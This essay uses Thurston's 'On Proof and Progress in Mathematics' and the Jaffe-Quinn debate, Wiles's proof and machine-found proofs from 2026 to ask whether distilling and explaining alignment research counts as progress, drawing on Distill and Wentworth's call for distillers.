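# Thurston's "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" as a model for alignment research

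## What Thurston argued, and whom he was answering

William Thurston (1946–2012) was an American mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1982 for work connecting topology and geometry. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians produce human understanding and that theorems are only part of it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Much of its output consists of explanations, clarified concepts and accounts of how neural networks work, so Thurston's case for counting such things as progress could be relevant to how the field judges its work.

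Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe of Harvard and Frank Quinn of Virginia Tech. They had cited his work as an example of what goes wrong when mathematicians claim more than they prove.

### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

In *"Theoretical Mathematics"* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn worried about the influence of physics on mathematics. String theorists and other physicists, above all Edward Witten, had begun to make striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some mathematicians were starting to imitate them. Jaffe and Quinn divided mathematical work into two stages. In the first, which they called "theoretical" mathematics by analogy with theoretical physics, people develop intuitions, make conjectures and sketch justifications. In the second, "rigorous" mathematics, they correct these guesses and make them reliable by proving them, so proof plays the role that experiment plays in physics. Physics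 had split into theorists and experimentalists around 1900, and Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematics might be starting to split the same way, without the customs that make the arrangement work in physics.

Their argument about harm is mostly about credit. Mathematicians don't normally reward the same result twice. If a famous person claims a theorem but supplies only a sketch, whoever later works out the proof is merely "filling in the details of a theorem by X". If X had called it a conjecture, the same work would have earned full recognition. So people stay away, nobody knows which parts are safe to build on, and work in the area stops. Their examples include Poincaré's early topology, the Italian school of algebraic geometry, and Thurston's geometrization theorem, a result about the structure of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They granted that Thurston's insight was grand and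 seemed to be right. But he had never fully published the proof, and they wrote that his claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many investigators.

As a remedy, Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors either give complete proofs or label their work as incomplete, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". Authors who left work incomplete should also leave a major share of the credit to whoever finished it. Jaffe and Quinn wanted to welcome speculation with these safeguards, but some readers thought they were hostile to it. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), objected that their picture of mathematics condemned the subject to "an arthritic old age". In the same collection, Armand Borel rejected dividing mathematics into a part with proofs and a part without. But he shared Jaffe and Quinn's complaint about Thurston's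 program, and thought a lack of solid foundations had probably harmed it.

### Thurston's argument

Thurston thought Jaffe and Quinn had judged everything on one scale, from speculation to rigor, and had overlooked most of what mathematicians do. He began by replacing the question "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" with "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" Starting from the first question means assuming that there is a uniform, settled practice of proving, and that progress consists of proving theorems. He admitted that the second sounds almost circular, and he considered an openly circular definition: mathematics includes the natural numbers and ordinary geometry, it is whatever mathematicians study, and mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of it. Under that definition, mathematics changes as people's ways of thinking change, which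 he thought it does.

Thurston called the view he rejected the definition-theorem-proof model, and offered it as a caricature of popular opinion. In this model, mathematicians start from some basic structures and axioms, state important questions about them as formal propositions, and try to prove or disprove each one from the axioms. The model leaves out where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn's speculation supplies that, but Thurston thought the model still omitted something more important. He judged mathematicians' success by whether their work helps other people think more clearly, rather than by how many theorems they produce.

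His main example of understanding is the derivative, the basic concept of calculus, and he listed seven ways of thinking about it. One is logical: $f'(x)=d$ means that, however small a margin $\epsilon>0$ you choose, some $\delta>0$ exists such that every change $h$ in $x$ with $0<|h|<\delta$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{f(x+h)-f(x)}{h}-d\right|<\epsilon.$$

Another is the geometric view that the derivative is the slope of the line tangent to the graph. A third is the microscopic view that it is the limit of what you see when you look at the function under stronger and stronger microscopes. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, we have $(3+h)^2=9+6h+h^2$. Since $h^2$ is tiny beside $6h$ when $h$ is small, the curve seen close up is nearly a straight line of slope 6. All three ways of thinking give 6. But a student who has only the first may have no idea why anyone would want the derivative, and would struggle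 to prove much with only the pictures.

These are different ways of conceiving one thing, Thurston stressed, and the differences start to evaporate once somebody translates them into precise definitions. (The formula in his own text has $\delta$ where the last $\epsilon$ belongs. Read literally, it would let a constant function have derivative 1: take $\delta=2$. Most mathematicians would repair the slip without stopping, which is close to what he goes on to say about how they read.)

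Understanding of this kind draws on language, spatial sense, logic and metaphor together, and it is hard to convey in writing. Thurston observed that when somebody proves a significant theorem, one specialist can often explain the solution to another in minutes. Presenting the same proof to the subfield takes an hour-long talk, and the written version is a 15- or 20-page paper that specialists need hours or perhaps days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and interrupt, so they can focus on what the listener is missing. Speakers are more formal in front of an audience, and the audience seldom asks the question on most people's minds. In a paper, the writer translates ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back. Experts cope by looking for the underlying idea and skipping the rest, much as someone familiar with toasters skips the 16-page manual.

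This breaks down outside the subfield. Thurston wrote that most of the audience at an average colloquium may be lost within five minutes and sit silently through the other 55. They lack the mental infrastructure (shared concepts, pictures and habits of thought) that people need to follow a result. A group can keep its ideas alive for years by talking, but newcomers take the written version more literally, and the formalism gradually displaces the thinking behind it. Good names help, as when "manifold" replaces a cumbersome passage about local coordinates and ten determinants. He recommended that mathematicians put far more energy into this infrastructure and consequently less into the most recent results.

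As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston wasn't sure what a proof was, and he learned by watching. Every field has theorems that people accept and quote, some of them with no written source. He was suspicious of this at first, but when he doubted a theorem he could ask, and people would give him an argument or send him to someone who could. He also came across published theorems that people in the field knew to be false. He concluded that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds and social relations of the people who work on a topic, and that documents play a supporting role. In his experience, mathematicians are poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at sensing where an argument is weak. A proof, as he came to understand it, is an argument that satisfies a community with a high standard. This is quite different from a formal proof, which is written out so fully that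 a computer can check every step.

Thurston wanted mathematicians to take more care, and to make their proofs clear and simple enough that any weakness would be easy to find. He said he was not advocating "any weakening of our community standard of proof", or criticizing people who study formal proofs or try to make arguments more formal.

He had some reason to be explicit. In October 1993, the month the editors received his essay, *Scientific American* ran a cover story, "The Death of Proof", that featured him prominently. He wrote to the magazine that this was "a golden age for mathematics and for proof". John Horgan, the journalist who wrote the story, gave his side after Thurston's death in *Scientific American*'s *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*. Horgan recalled that Thurston read a draft and liked its overall thrust, then distanced himself because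 he feared the article would harm his efforts at reform. If Horgan remembers correctly, the letter was partly tactical. But the essay's position doesn't depend on the letter, because a community can rely on its members' judgement of proofs only if their standard is high.

If understanding is the product, mathematicians reward too narrow a part of the work. The usual reward is what Thurston called theorem-credit, the professional recognition for being first to prove a theorem, and he thought the emphasis on it slowed mathematics down. He compared research to soccer, where one or two players score the goals but nobody concludes that the others wasted their efforts. A group of mathematicians advances with a shared collection of ideas, and one member or another will almost inevitably prove the theorems directly in its path. People can sometimes predict which theorems these will be, but it is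 much harder to predict who will prove them. Whoever does has depended on the group, and the theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it. Jaffe and Quinn proposed recognizing speculators and provers separately, but Thurston thought this had the same problem because it still measured progress in theorems. He didn't offer a way to measure the contributions of those who don't prove the theorems, an omission that matters to anyone who has to decide whom to hire.

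### Jaffe and Quinn's reply

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), called the essay extremely thoughtful. They agreed that mathematicians who speculate are part of a team and must share credit, but they disagreed with Thurston about understanding. They thought he was describing the level a teacher hopes to instill in students, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to use or extend it. They conceded that papers are a poor introduction, but called them "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery".

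This doesn't quite fit Thurston's own example, because a specialist who picks up a new proof in minutes can presumably use it. But the specialist needed years of preparation to be able to do that, and probably spent much of that time on papers. A weaker objection remains, which is that quick informal exchange depends on expertise that it may not produce on its own.

Jaffe and Quinn's best point is probably that Thurston, whom they called a mathematician "of extraordinary power", should be very careful about extrapolating from his experience to other people's needs. He was confident in the social standard because he was at Berkeley and could ask other mathematicians. The historian Jeremy Gray had noted that people who work away from the main centers don't know how far experts discount a claim. Jaffe and Quinn added that "away" should cover time as well as distance, since later generations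 have only the literature. Thurston partly conceded this in his remark about newcomers and formalism, but he concluded that mathematicians should write down more of their thinking.

They were less fair in saying that he wanted "a relaxation of the emphasis on rigor", since he had denied wanting weaker standards. The description has some basis, because emphasis is different from standards and he did ask for a shift of effort away from new results. But someone who read only the reply would get the wrong idea of the essay.

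Thurston and his critics Jaffe and Quinn disagreed most sharply over written documents. Jaffe and Quinn held that mathematicians determine what is true through rigorous papers, and that they also find techniques for other problems and clues to new phenomena in proofs. In their view, written documents "really are primary". Both sides cited the same piece of evidence.

### Wiles's proof as a test

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge on June 23, 1993. Rubin and Silverberg, in *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* (1994), explained the strategy. Suppose there were a solution. Then one could write down the curve

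$$y^2=x(x+a^n)(x-b^n).$$

Kenneth Ribet had already proved that such a curve cannot be "modular". Roughly, a curve is modular if, for all but finitely many primes, the number of solutions its equation has modulo the prime matches the corresponding coefficient of a certain highly symmetric function. Wiles announced that a large class of curves, including this one, is modular. Together, the two results imply that the curve cannot exist, so there is no solution.

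Experts believed him quickly. One number theorist wrote, "It's an amazing piece of work", in an e-mail archived by the Interesting People mailing list (1993). Thurston was writing before anyone had publicly admitted a problem. He used the episode to illustrate his social standard of proof, because the experts had accepted the proof as basically correct from its high-level ideas, long before they could check the details. He added that the episode would illustrate his point however the checking turned out.

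Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer asked Wiles a question that exposed a critical gap in his original proof. In early December 1993, Wiles announced that one calculation, an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group, was "not yet complete as it stands". Jaffe and Quinn wrote their reply that same month. They pointed out that the experts had been careful to say that only the details could be authoritative, and the result was uncertain because the details were inconclusive.

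Wiles repaired the proof in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, wrote that their joint paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". Wiles's plan was to compare two algebraic objects. One describes every candidate of a certain kind and the other describes the candidates that come from modular functions, so if the two are equal, every candidate is modular. His first attempt to prove them equal used a tool from number theory, the Euler system, whose higher levels nobody could construct. The new proof kept the plan that had convinced people in June 1993 but replaced this essential step, proving equality in a basic case by another route and then extending it to the rest.

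This supports Thurston's description of how experts come to believe a proof. It gives much less support to his stronger claim that the flow of ideas and the social standard are "much more reliable than formal documents". For about fifteen months there was no complete proof. Experts judged the strategy well, but they could not tell from that whether the Selmer group calculation worked, and Wiles was close to giving up before he found a way around it. If he had given up, the episode might now be on Jaffe and Quinn's list of cautionary tales. Because the argument came in distinct steps, Rubin and Silverberg could also say which results held without the missing calculation, including an infinite family of new modular curves. But the gap was found by a knowledgeable reader who worked through the argument and asked its author a question, not by mechanically checking symbols. Finding it took both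 a detailed argument and a conversation.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable mathematics. Thurston had called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present. "Out of reach" is now out of date, but "mostly irrelevant" has held up better in this case. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already leading an effort to formalize the theorem, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that mathematically we learn "essentially nothing" from the new proof, because most number theorists were already certain. He still intends to build a document through which people can explore the modern version of the proof. But Buzzard is also uneasy about papers in his field that assume results "known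 to the experts", a practice Thurston met at Berkeley and came to trust, and he looks forward to machines revealing exactly what those papers assume.

Jaffe and Quinn ended by suggesting, without developing the idea, that Thurston's analysis may fit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have far less effective tools for establishing reliability. Where people can prove little, they have to rely more on shared understanding, but they also find it harder to notice when that understanding is wrong. Wiles's reviewer could point to one calculation, and Wiles could agree that it was incomplete, but researchers in a field without proofs will often have nothing so definite to point to.

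## Three tests of the claim within mathematics

Thurston's main evidence that theorems are only part of progress came from his own career. Mathematicians left one subject when he proved theorems in it quickly, but they joined another where he put most of his effort into explaining. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 add a case he could only partly foresee, in which a computer produces a correct proof before any person understands it.

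### Foliations

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, roughly as pages make up a book. When Thurston started working on foliations as a graduate student, several groups of geometers were interested in them. He soon proved some major theorems, including a necessary and sufficient condition for a space to have a foliation. He published the most important ones in conventional papers, and could hardly write fast enough to keep up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and fairly soon he moved on too.

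By the time Thurston wrote the essay, he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to what people in the field had known at its height. Yet his work in the field was a great success by the definition-theorem-proof model. He had also published his main proofs, so the trouble cannot have been the kind Jaffe and Quinn worried about.

He gave two explanations. The first was that his papers were too hard to get into. The field was young and had no standard background, so he drew on whatever he had learned from others and wrote down his conclusions without explaining that background. The hints he sometimes added, such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", mystified most of his readers. The second was that he was leaving other mathematicians very little credit to earn. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand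 the subject for themselves and needed credit for proving theorems.

The obvious rival explanation is that the field had run out of good problems. Thurston rejected it because many approachable questions remained, and the few people who stayed went on to do interesting work. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because every subject has open questions, and a graduate student wants to know whether they are better than the ones in neighboring fields.

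Thurston's two explanations for why people left the field are also hard to separate. A student who expected him to prove the next theorem first would have had reason to leave even if his papers had been perfectly clear. So the episode is fairly good evidence that a supply of theorems doesn't keep a field alive, but weaker evidence about whether better exposition would have saved this one.

### Three-manifolds

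A three-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. Thurston's geometrization conjecture is, roughly, that every three-manifold can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Two or three years after proposing it, he proved it for Haken manifolds, a large class of three-manifolds that contain suitable surfaces to cut along. His work relied on hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists then regarded as an obscure side branch, and it took them a while just to understand what the conjecture meant.

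This time Thurston concentrated on the background, partly because of what had happened with foliations and partly because of social pressure. Every couple of months he sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he tried to put his real thoughts into the notes. People in many places ran seminars on them. They typically responded that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

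Thurston also found out how much the time needed to explain a proof depends on the audience. At a summer workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture before they would begin to understand. Other parts took two minutes with the analysts and an hour with the topologists. Many other parts should have taken two minutes, but nobody in the audience had the mental infrastructure to follow them in less than an hour.

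Thurston wrote papers containing the substantive parts of the proof and got almost no feedback on them. But he reported that by 1993 quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the concepts, and the subject was thriving. He had been slow to state and publish theorems he could prove, which he thought left other people room to earn credit, and some of them published their own proofs of the Haken case. Jaffe and Quinn had called Thurston's unpublished proof a roadblock. They gave the episode only a paragraph, and Thurston gave no counts of papers or students, so it's hard to say who was right about the field as a whole, and each side could be right about different people.

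Thurston made one prediction that we can check. He wrote that a proof of the full conjecture was unlikely to extend his own and would probably make proofs of special cases obsolete. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by another route. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Richard Hamilton had introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that gradually changes the distances within a space, in the hope of driving the space toward a standard geometry. Perelman's breakthroughs made this approach work.

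This supports Thurston's view that mathematicians needed his ways of thinking more than his proof. It also partly supports Jaffe and Quinn, because Thurston had labeled the full statement a conjecture, as they wanted people to do, so whoever proved it could still get full credit.

The two episodes make a poor experiment for comparing proving with explaining. Thurston changed two things at once by explaining more and claiming fewer theorems. The subjects also differed. He listed about ten areas of mathematics that fed into the work on three-manifolds, so many more people might join, and he was better known by then. There is no third field in which he did neither to serve as a comparison. The only account is Thurston's own, written years later in answer to an attack on his conduct. Foliations may well be a counterexample to the idea that progress is simply the number of theorems proved, and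 one counterexample is enough to refute that idea, but showing that infrastructure makes fields grow would take more than one success.

In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor object to a related habit of supporting general conclusions about mathematics with isolated quotations from famous mathematicians. Their leading example is Thurston's essay. They counted over 900 citations of its four printings on Google Scholar, including some in their own papers. They say Thurston was defending himself against a serious accusation, so readers should treat the essay as an argument about mathematical practice and look for its premises, rather than read it as a neutral description.

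Hanna and Larvor also cite surveys in which mathematicians disagreed more than one might expect. In one, 109 mathematicians judged a short proof of a fact from elementary calculus. Of these, 29 called it valid, and the 80 who called it invalid gave three different reasons among them. In another, most of the 112 mathematicians who rated the beauty of a proof from a book of famously neat proofs put it below the midpoint. But the participants worked alone, and Thurston's standard of proof depends on people talking to each other. Hanna and Larvor acknowledge this objection and turn to public debates among mathematicians, where they also find plenty of disagreement.

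I think the criticism works against many people who quote the essay and less well against the essay.

Thurston warned against assuming that proof is practiced uniformly, and said that in some algebraic fields documents may come closer to "carrying the life of the field". Hanna and Larvor argue that, by its own logic, his case applies only to pioneering research that the mathematical community cannot yet assess. Such research was a small part of mathematics when they wrote, but is now a much larger part.

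### Proofs that AI systems found in 2026

Thurston had already considered how computers might affect proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the result was true. He compared their reaction to that of a beginner who prints the first 10,000 primes and then realizes the printout isn't what they wanted.

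Thurston was more optimistic about formal proofs than his phrase "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" suggests on its own. He called formalization a very worthwhile project and expected interactive programs for it to become part of mathematicians' normal working environment "in not too many years". He saw difficulty in coordinating definitions, since a choice that suits one part of mathematics affects a huge number of choices elsewhere. He also thought people would have to rewrite old papers from scratch.

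In May 1994 someone asked Thurston about the timing. "It could be 5 years, it could be 50", he wrote, and he thought it almost inevitable within 50. Peter Doyle, a mathematician who had persuaded Thurston to modify an earlier draft of the essay, forwarded the answer to a mailing list on formal proof (Doyle 1994). Doyle suggested that "formal deductions are for computers, and proofs are for people."

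The Jacobian conjecture is a good test of this division. Consider a map $F$ that takes a point with several complex coordinates to another such point, where each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, then $F$ can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that $F$ can then be undone everywhere at once, by another polynomial map. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the AI system Claude Fable:

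$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).\end{aligned}$$

The Jacobian determinant of $F$ is $-2$ everywhere. But $F$ takes the three points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. You can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate at the second point is $2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}2=0$. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the example by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and report that other machine-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

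None of this explains why such a map exists. Terence Tao, in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, wrote that it looks like "a massive miracle". A general map of the same degree has 360 coefficients to adjust, and they would have to satisfy 1,329 equations for the determinant to be constant. (Tao's post has 120 and 1,299. The 120 is for one of the three coordinates, and the 1,299 seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

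Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao reworked it so that it needed little algebraic geometry. Multiplying a linear expression $L$ by a quadratic expression $Q$, both in two variables, gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been $L$, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is where the three points come from. The explanation also requires a quantity called the resultant of $L$ and $Q$ to equal 1, which keeps the root of $L$ apart from the roots of $Q$. The roots therefore can't be mixed up when the cubic changes slightly, so the multiplication can be undone locally.

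The pairs that remain form a four-dimensional space. The counterexample requires a three-dimensional slice of this space that a polynomial change of coordinates turns into ordinary complex space. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and one works. Tao checked this by calculation but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He posted this on July 21, so people had the counterexample for about a day before they had most of the explanation.

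A result from October shows how much a machine-found proof can depend on ideas people already share. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and for decades nobody had improved the exponent. The textbook methods for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ points in a network take about $n^3$ steps. Researchers had hypothesized that neither exponent could be improved, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to "understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" it.

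The algorithm computes selected entries of a product of two matrices. It adapts an old method of Don Coppersmith's by skipping the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that works is one Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

The algorithm speeds up a long list of problems because people had spent years proving reductions between them. A reduction shows that a fast method for problem B would give a fast method for problem A. Researchers had mostly used reductions as evidence that B was hard, but once B proves easier than expected, they become algorithms for A. This fits Thurston's picture of a team whose shared ideas let somebody score. It fits his trust in the community's judgement less well, since many specialists regarded a problem central to these reductions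 as reliably hard, and the new algorithm solves a lopsided version of it quickly.

Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents. Suppose the entry wanted is $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$. Setting $a_3=0$ and $b_3=-(b_1+b_2)$, they use an identity that one can write as

$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(u_1+a_j)(v_j+b_j)+(u_2-a_j)v_j\big]-(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2+v_3).$$

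The right side of this identity has seven multiplications and the left side has two, but the identity holds for any $u$'s and $v$'s, so one can choose them so that many entries share the six products in the sum. In the basic rule, $6^k$ shared products serve $k\cdot6^{k-1}$ entries, or $6/k$ products per entry. If $k$ is large and the algorithm needs enough of the entries, each one takes little more than the single multiplication it doesn't share, and repeating the step compounds the reduction.

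This is the kind of explanation Thurston wanted, and AI agents helped produce it. A large group of agents explored candidate simplifications, while Karingula and Lovett directed the work, evaluated the arguments, and refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex. Doyle's division of labor no longer holds if machines also help make proofs understandable to people.

Thurston's claim depends partly on what understanding is. Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) begins with a quotation from Thurston and argues that understanding some mathematics means having certain abilities, such as finding similar proofs or recognizing when a result applies. Avigad deliberately leaves open whether a student, a community or a neural network has them. This makes Thurston's claim easier to test, because we can ask what people can do after an explanation that they couldn't do before. On this account, a system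 that can simplify and extend a proof also has some understanding of it. That wouldn't be enough for Thurston, because his measure was human understanding.

The question became more pressing on October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. Klainerman called the release hostile and complained that hundreds of results had arrived with little explanation of their central ideas, leaving mathematicians to check and digest them. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) were more generous about the manuscripts, and said many contained sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections. They also worried that results were appearing much faster than people could process them. But they thought the more fundamental problem was that an explanation in a manuscript doesn't show that the people who released it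 understood the work or took responsibility for it.

Hadari and Koberda also discuss the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released some seventeen million lines of Lean. The next day, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement. Mathematicians then had excellent reason to accept the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument works and where else its ideas might lead.

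Many mathematicians conclude that understanding is now the scarce product. Klainerman thinks that even if machines did all the theorem proving, people would still have to decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating. In *Mathematical Illustration*, Harriss and Stange (2026) ask what we have gained if an AI system gives us a verifiable but "incomprehensible or unenlightening" proof of a famous conjecture.

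One answer is that we have gained something we can rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which arises because no researcher can check everything personally and which Lean eases. Hanna and Larvor quote the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who used a proof assistant so that he didn't have to go home and worry about mistakes. They also reject Thurston's remark that mathematicians have "good human processes" for checking proofs, citing Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which few people outside his circle understand.

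Thurston granted part of this when he wrote that people sometimes want a validated result "so that they can quote it and rely on it", without learning it. The Jacobian counterexample was useful in this way before anyone could explain it, because people could stop trying to prove the conjecture in three dimensions. If one of the OpenAI manuscripts has no computer-checked proof, somebody still has to work through the argument before others can safely use it.

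Future developments in the affected fields should be better evidence than Thurston's memories. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medalist, said that OpenAI's release had "annihilated" his field of research, which is close to what people told Thurston about foliations. Mathematicians have responded with seminars and expositions of individual results, much as they did to Thurston's notes on three-manifolds. If Thurston was right about why people left foliations, good explanations will help but may not be enough, because young researchers will also need some way to earn credit for work other than being first to prove a theorem.

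## Does explaining other people's alignment research count as research?

Machine learning researchers have tried to create this kind of credit for people who explain ideas. Chris Olah and Shan Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) lists Thurston's essay among its references and makes a similar case about research in general. Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Carter published it in Distill, a new online journal that they hoped would help solve the problem they described.

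### Research debt

Olah and Carter use the term "research debt" for the explaining and digesting that a field has left undone. They compare it to technical debt, which programmers build up when they write software quickly and leave problems that will slow them down later.

*Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020), a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post their work, quotes the four forms of research debt that Olah and Carter listed. The first is poor exposition, where nobody has explained an important idea well, so everyone has to struggle with it. The second is undigested ideas, which stay rough because nobody has found the right analogies and language. The third is bad notation and abstractions, which fields get stuck with because they came first. For example, physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. The fourth is noise, meaning so many papers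 that nobody can easily tell which ones deserve attention. Olah and Carter thought experts experience research debt mainly as noise.

"Research Debt" argues that a writer explains something once, while every reader has to work to understand it. If a writer spends ten extra hours on a paper and this saves each of 50 readers half an hour, the readers save 25 hours in total. With 20 readers, they would save only the ten hours the writer spent. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours.

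The same reasoning limits how large a field can get while its members still follow each other's work. If each of $N$ researchers spends $a$ hours explaining their own work and $b$ hours understanding each colleague's, then each spends $a+b(N-1)$ hours. Suppose everyone has 400 hours a year for this. With $a=40$ and $b=4$, the field can have at most 91 members. If they spend 80 hours explaining and this halves the reading time, the limit rises to 161. Beyond that size, people specialize and the field fragments.

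The argument is weaker for a small field. If only ten people will ever read a piece of alignment theory, the ten extra hours spent explaining it save those readers five hours in total. The argument is also weaker when the explainer isn't the original researcher, because they have to understand the work first. If that takes 20 hours, the explainer in the example with 50 readers spends 30 hours to save readers 25.

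Olah and Carter called the remedy research distillation, which means reworking existing research to make it easier to understand. (This is unrelated to distillation in machine learning, which means training one model on another's outputs.) They thought that a good explanation often transforms the idea, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. The blog post *Exposition as science* gives an example from linear algebra. Sheldon Axler wanted to teach the subject while putting off determinants as long as possible, so he had to rework the proofs of many standard results. If explaining is often like this, a field can't leave it to people who don't understand the research well.

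In Olah and Carter's experience, lots of people want to do this work, but they have no career path and few role models, and their colleagues don't see it as a real research contribution. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes the same attitude among mathematicians, for whom "expository work counts negative".

Most of this is close to Thurston's case for building mental infrastructure and rewarding more than theorems. Olah and Carter differ from him on who should do the explaining. Thurston asked mathematicians in general to put more energy into communicating, and he explained his own theorems. Olah and Carter wanted distillers to be a recognized kind of researcher, like theorists and experimentalists. They also had a practical answer to the problem of theorem-credit, which Thurston had left unanswered. If institutions reward publications, a journal could publish explanations.

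### What happened to Distill

Distill published articles with interactive diagrams and offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas. After a little over a year, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, so other researchers used the articles.

The journal Distill went on hiatus in July 2021. Distill (2021) explained that its volunteer editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They also had to support authors closely and then decide whether to reject their work. Several volunteers burned out, and the one-year hiatus became indefinite.

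The editors had also stopped believing in their original plan, which was that a journal would let people who write explanations benefit from the ordinary academic incentives. After four years, it seemed to them that the more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that the journal didn't sway the more conservative ones. They now thought the main obstacle was that such articles take enormous effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills. These are impressions, and the editors gave no data on hiring or promotion. But they had spent years on the original plan, so they probably didn't give it up lightly.

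The argument that explaining research saves more time than it takes still holds. If a million readers each saved one minute, they would save over 16,000 hours, which is probably far more than the editors spent. But the benefit went to readers rather than to the volunteers who did the work, and a net saving of time doesn't mean anyone will pay for that work.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, has tried a format that takes less work. It has had a track for blog posts since 2022, and it invites authors to review past work and develop new intuitions about it. Reviewers consider the "clarity and pedagogy of the exposition", according to ICLR's *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*. Authors may not use posts to advertise their own past publications, so the track is mostly for explaining other people's work. The organizers want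 to avoid Distill's standard of 100 or more hours per article, and they let accepted authors present a poster at the conference. But in their call for 2026, they still say that blog posts are less recognized than standard publications, and that it would be unreasonable to expect most researchers to write them.

### Wentworth's call for distillers

John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022) brought the idea of a separate role for explaining research into alignment. Wentworth argues from his own experience as an alignment researcher and doesn't mention Thurston. He thought that many technical researchers in the field were bad to mediocre at explaining their ideas, and that writing good explanations delayed new results even for those who could do it. He published one of his own posts about two months after he had the rough mathematics. He didn't think its explanation was all that good, and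 he still hadn't explained why the result was interesting.

Wentworth described two jobs. An independent distiller chooses published work and explains it, as Rob Miles does in YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking. Mark Xu had done this with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Both jobs require people to invent examples while they read or discuss a mathematical argument, and to find the intuitive story behind it. They also have to do most of the work of communication themselves, so that neither the researcher nor the reader needs to make much effort.

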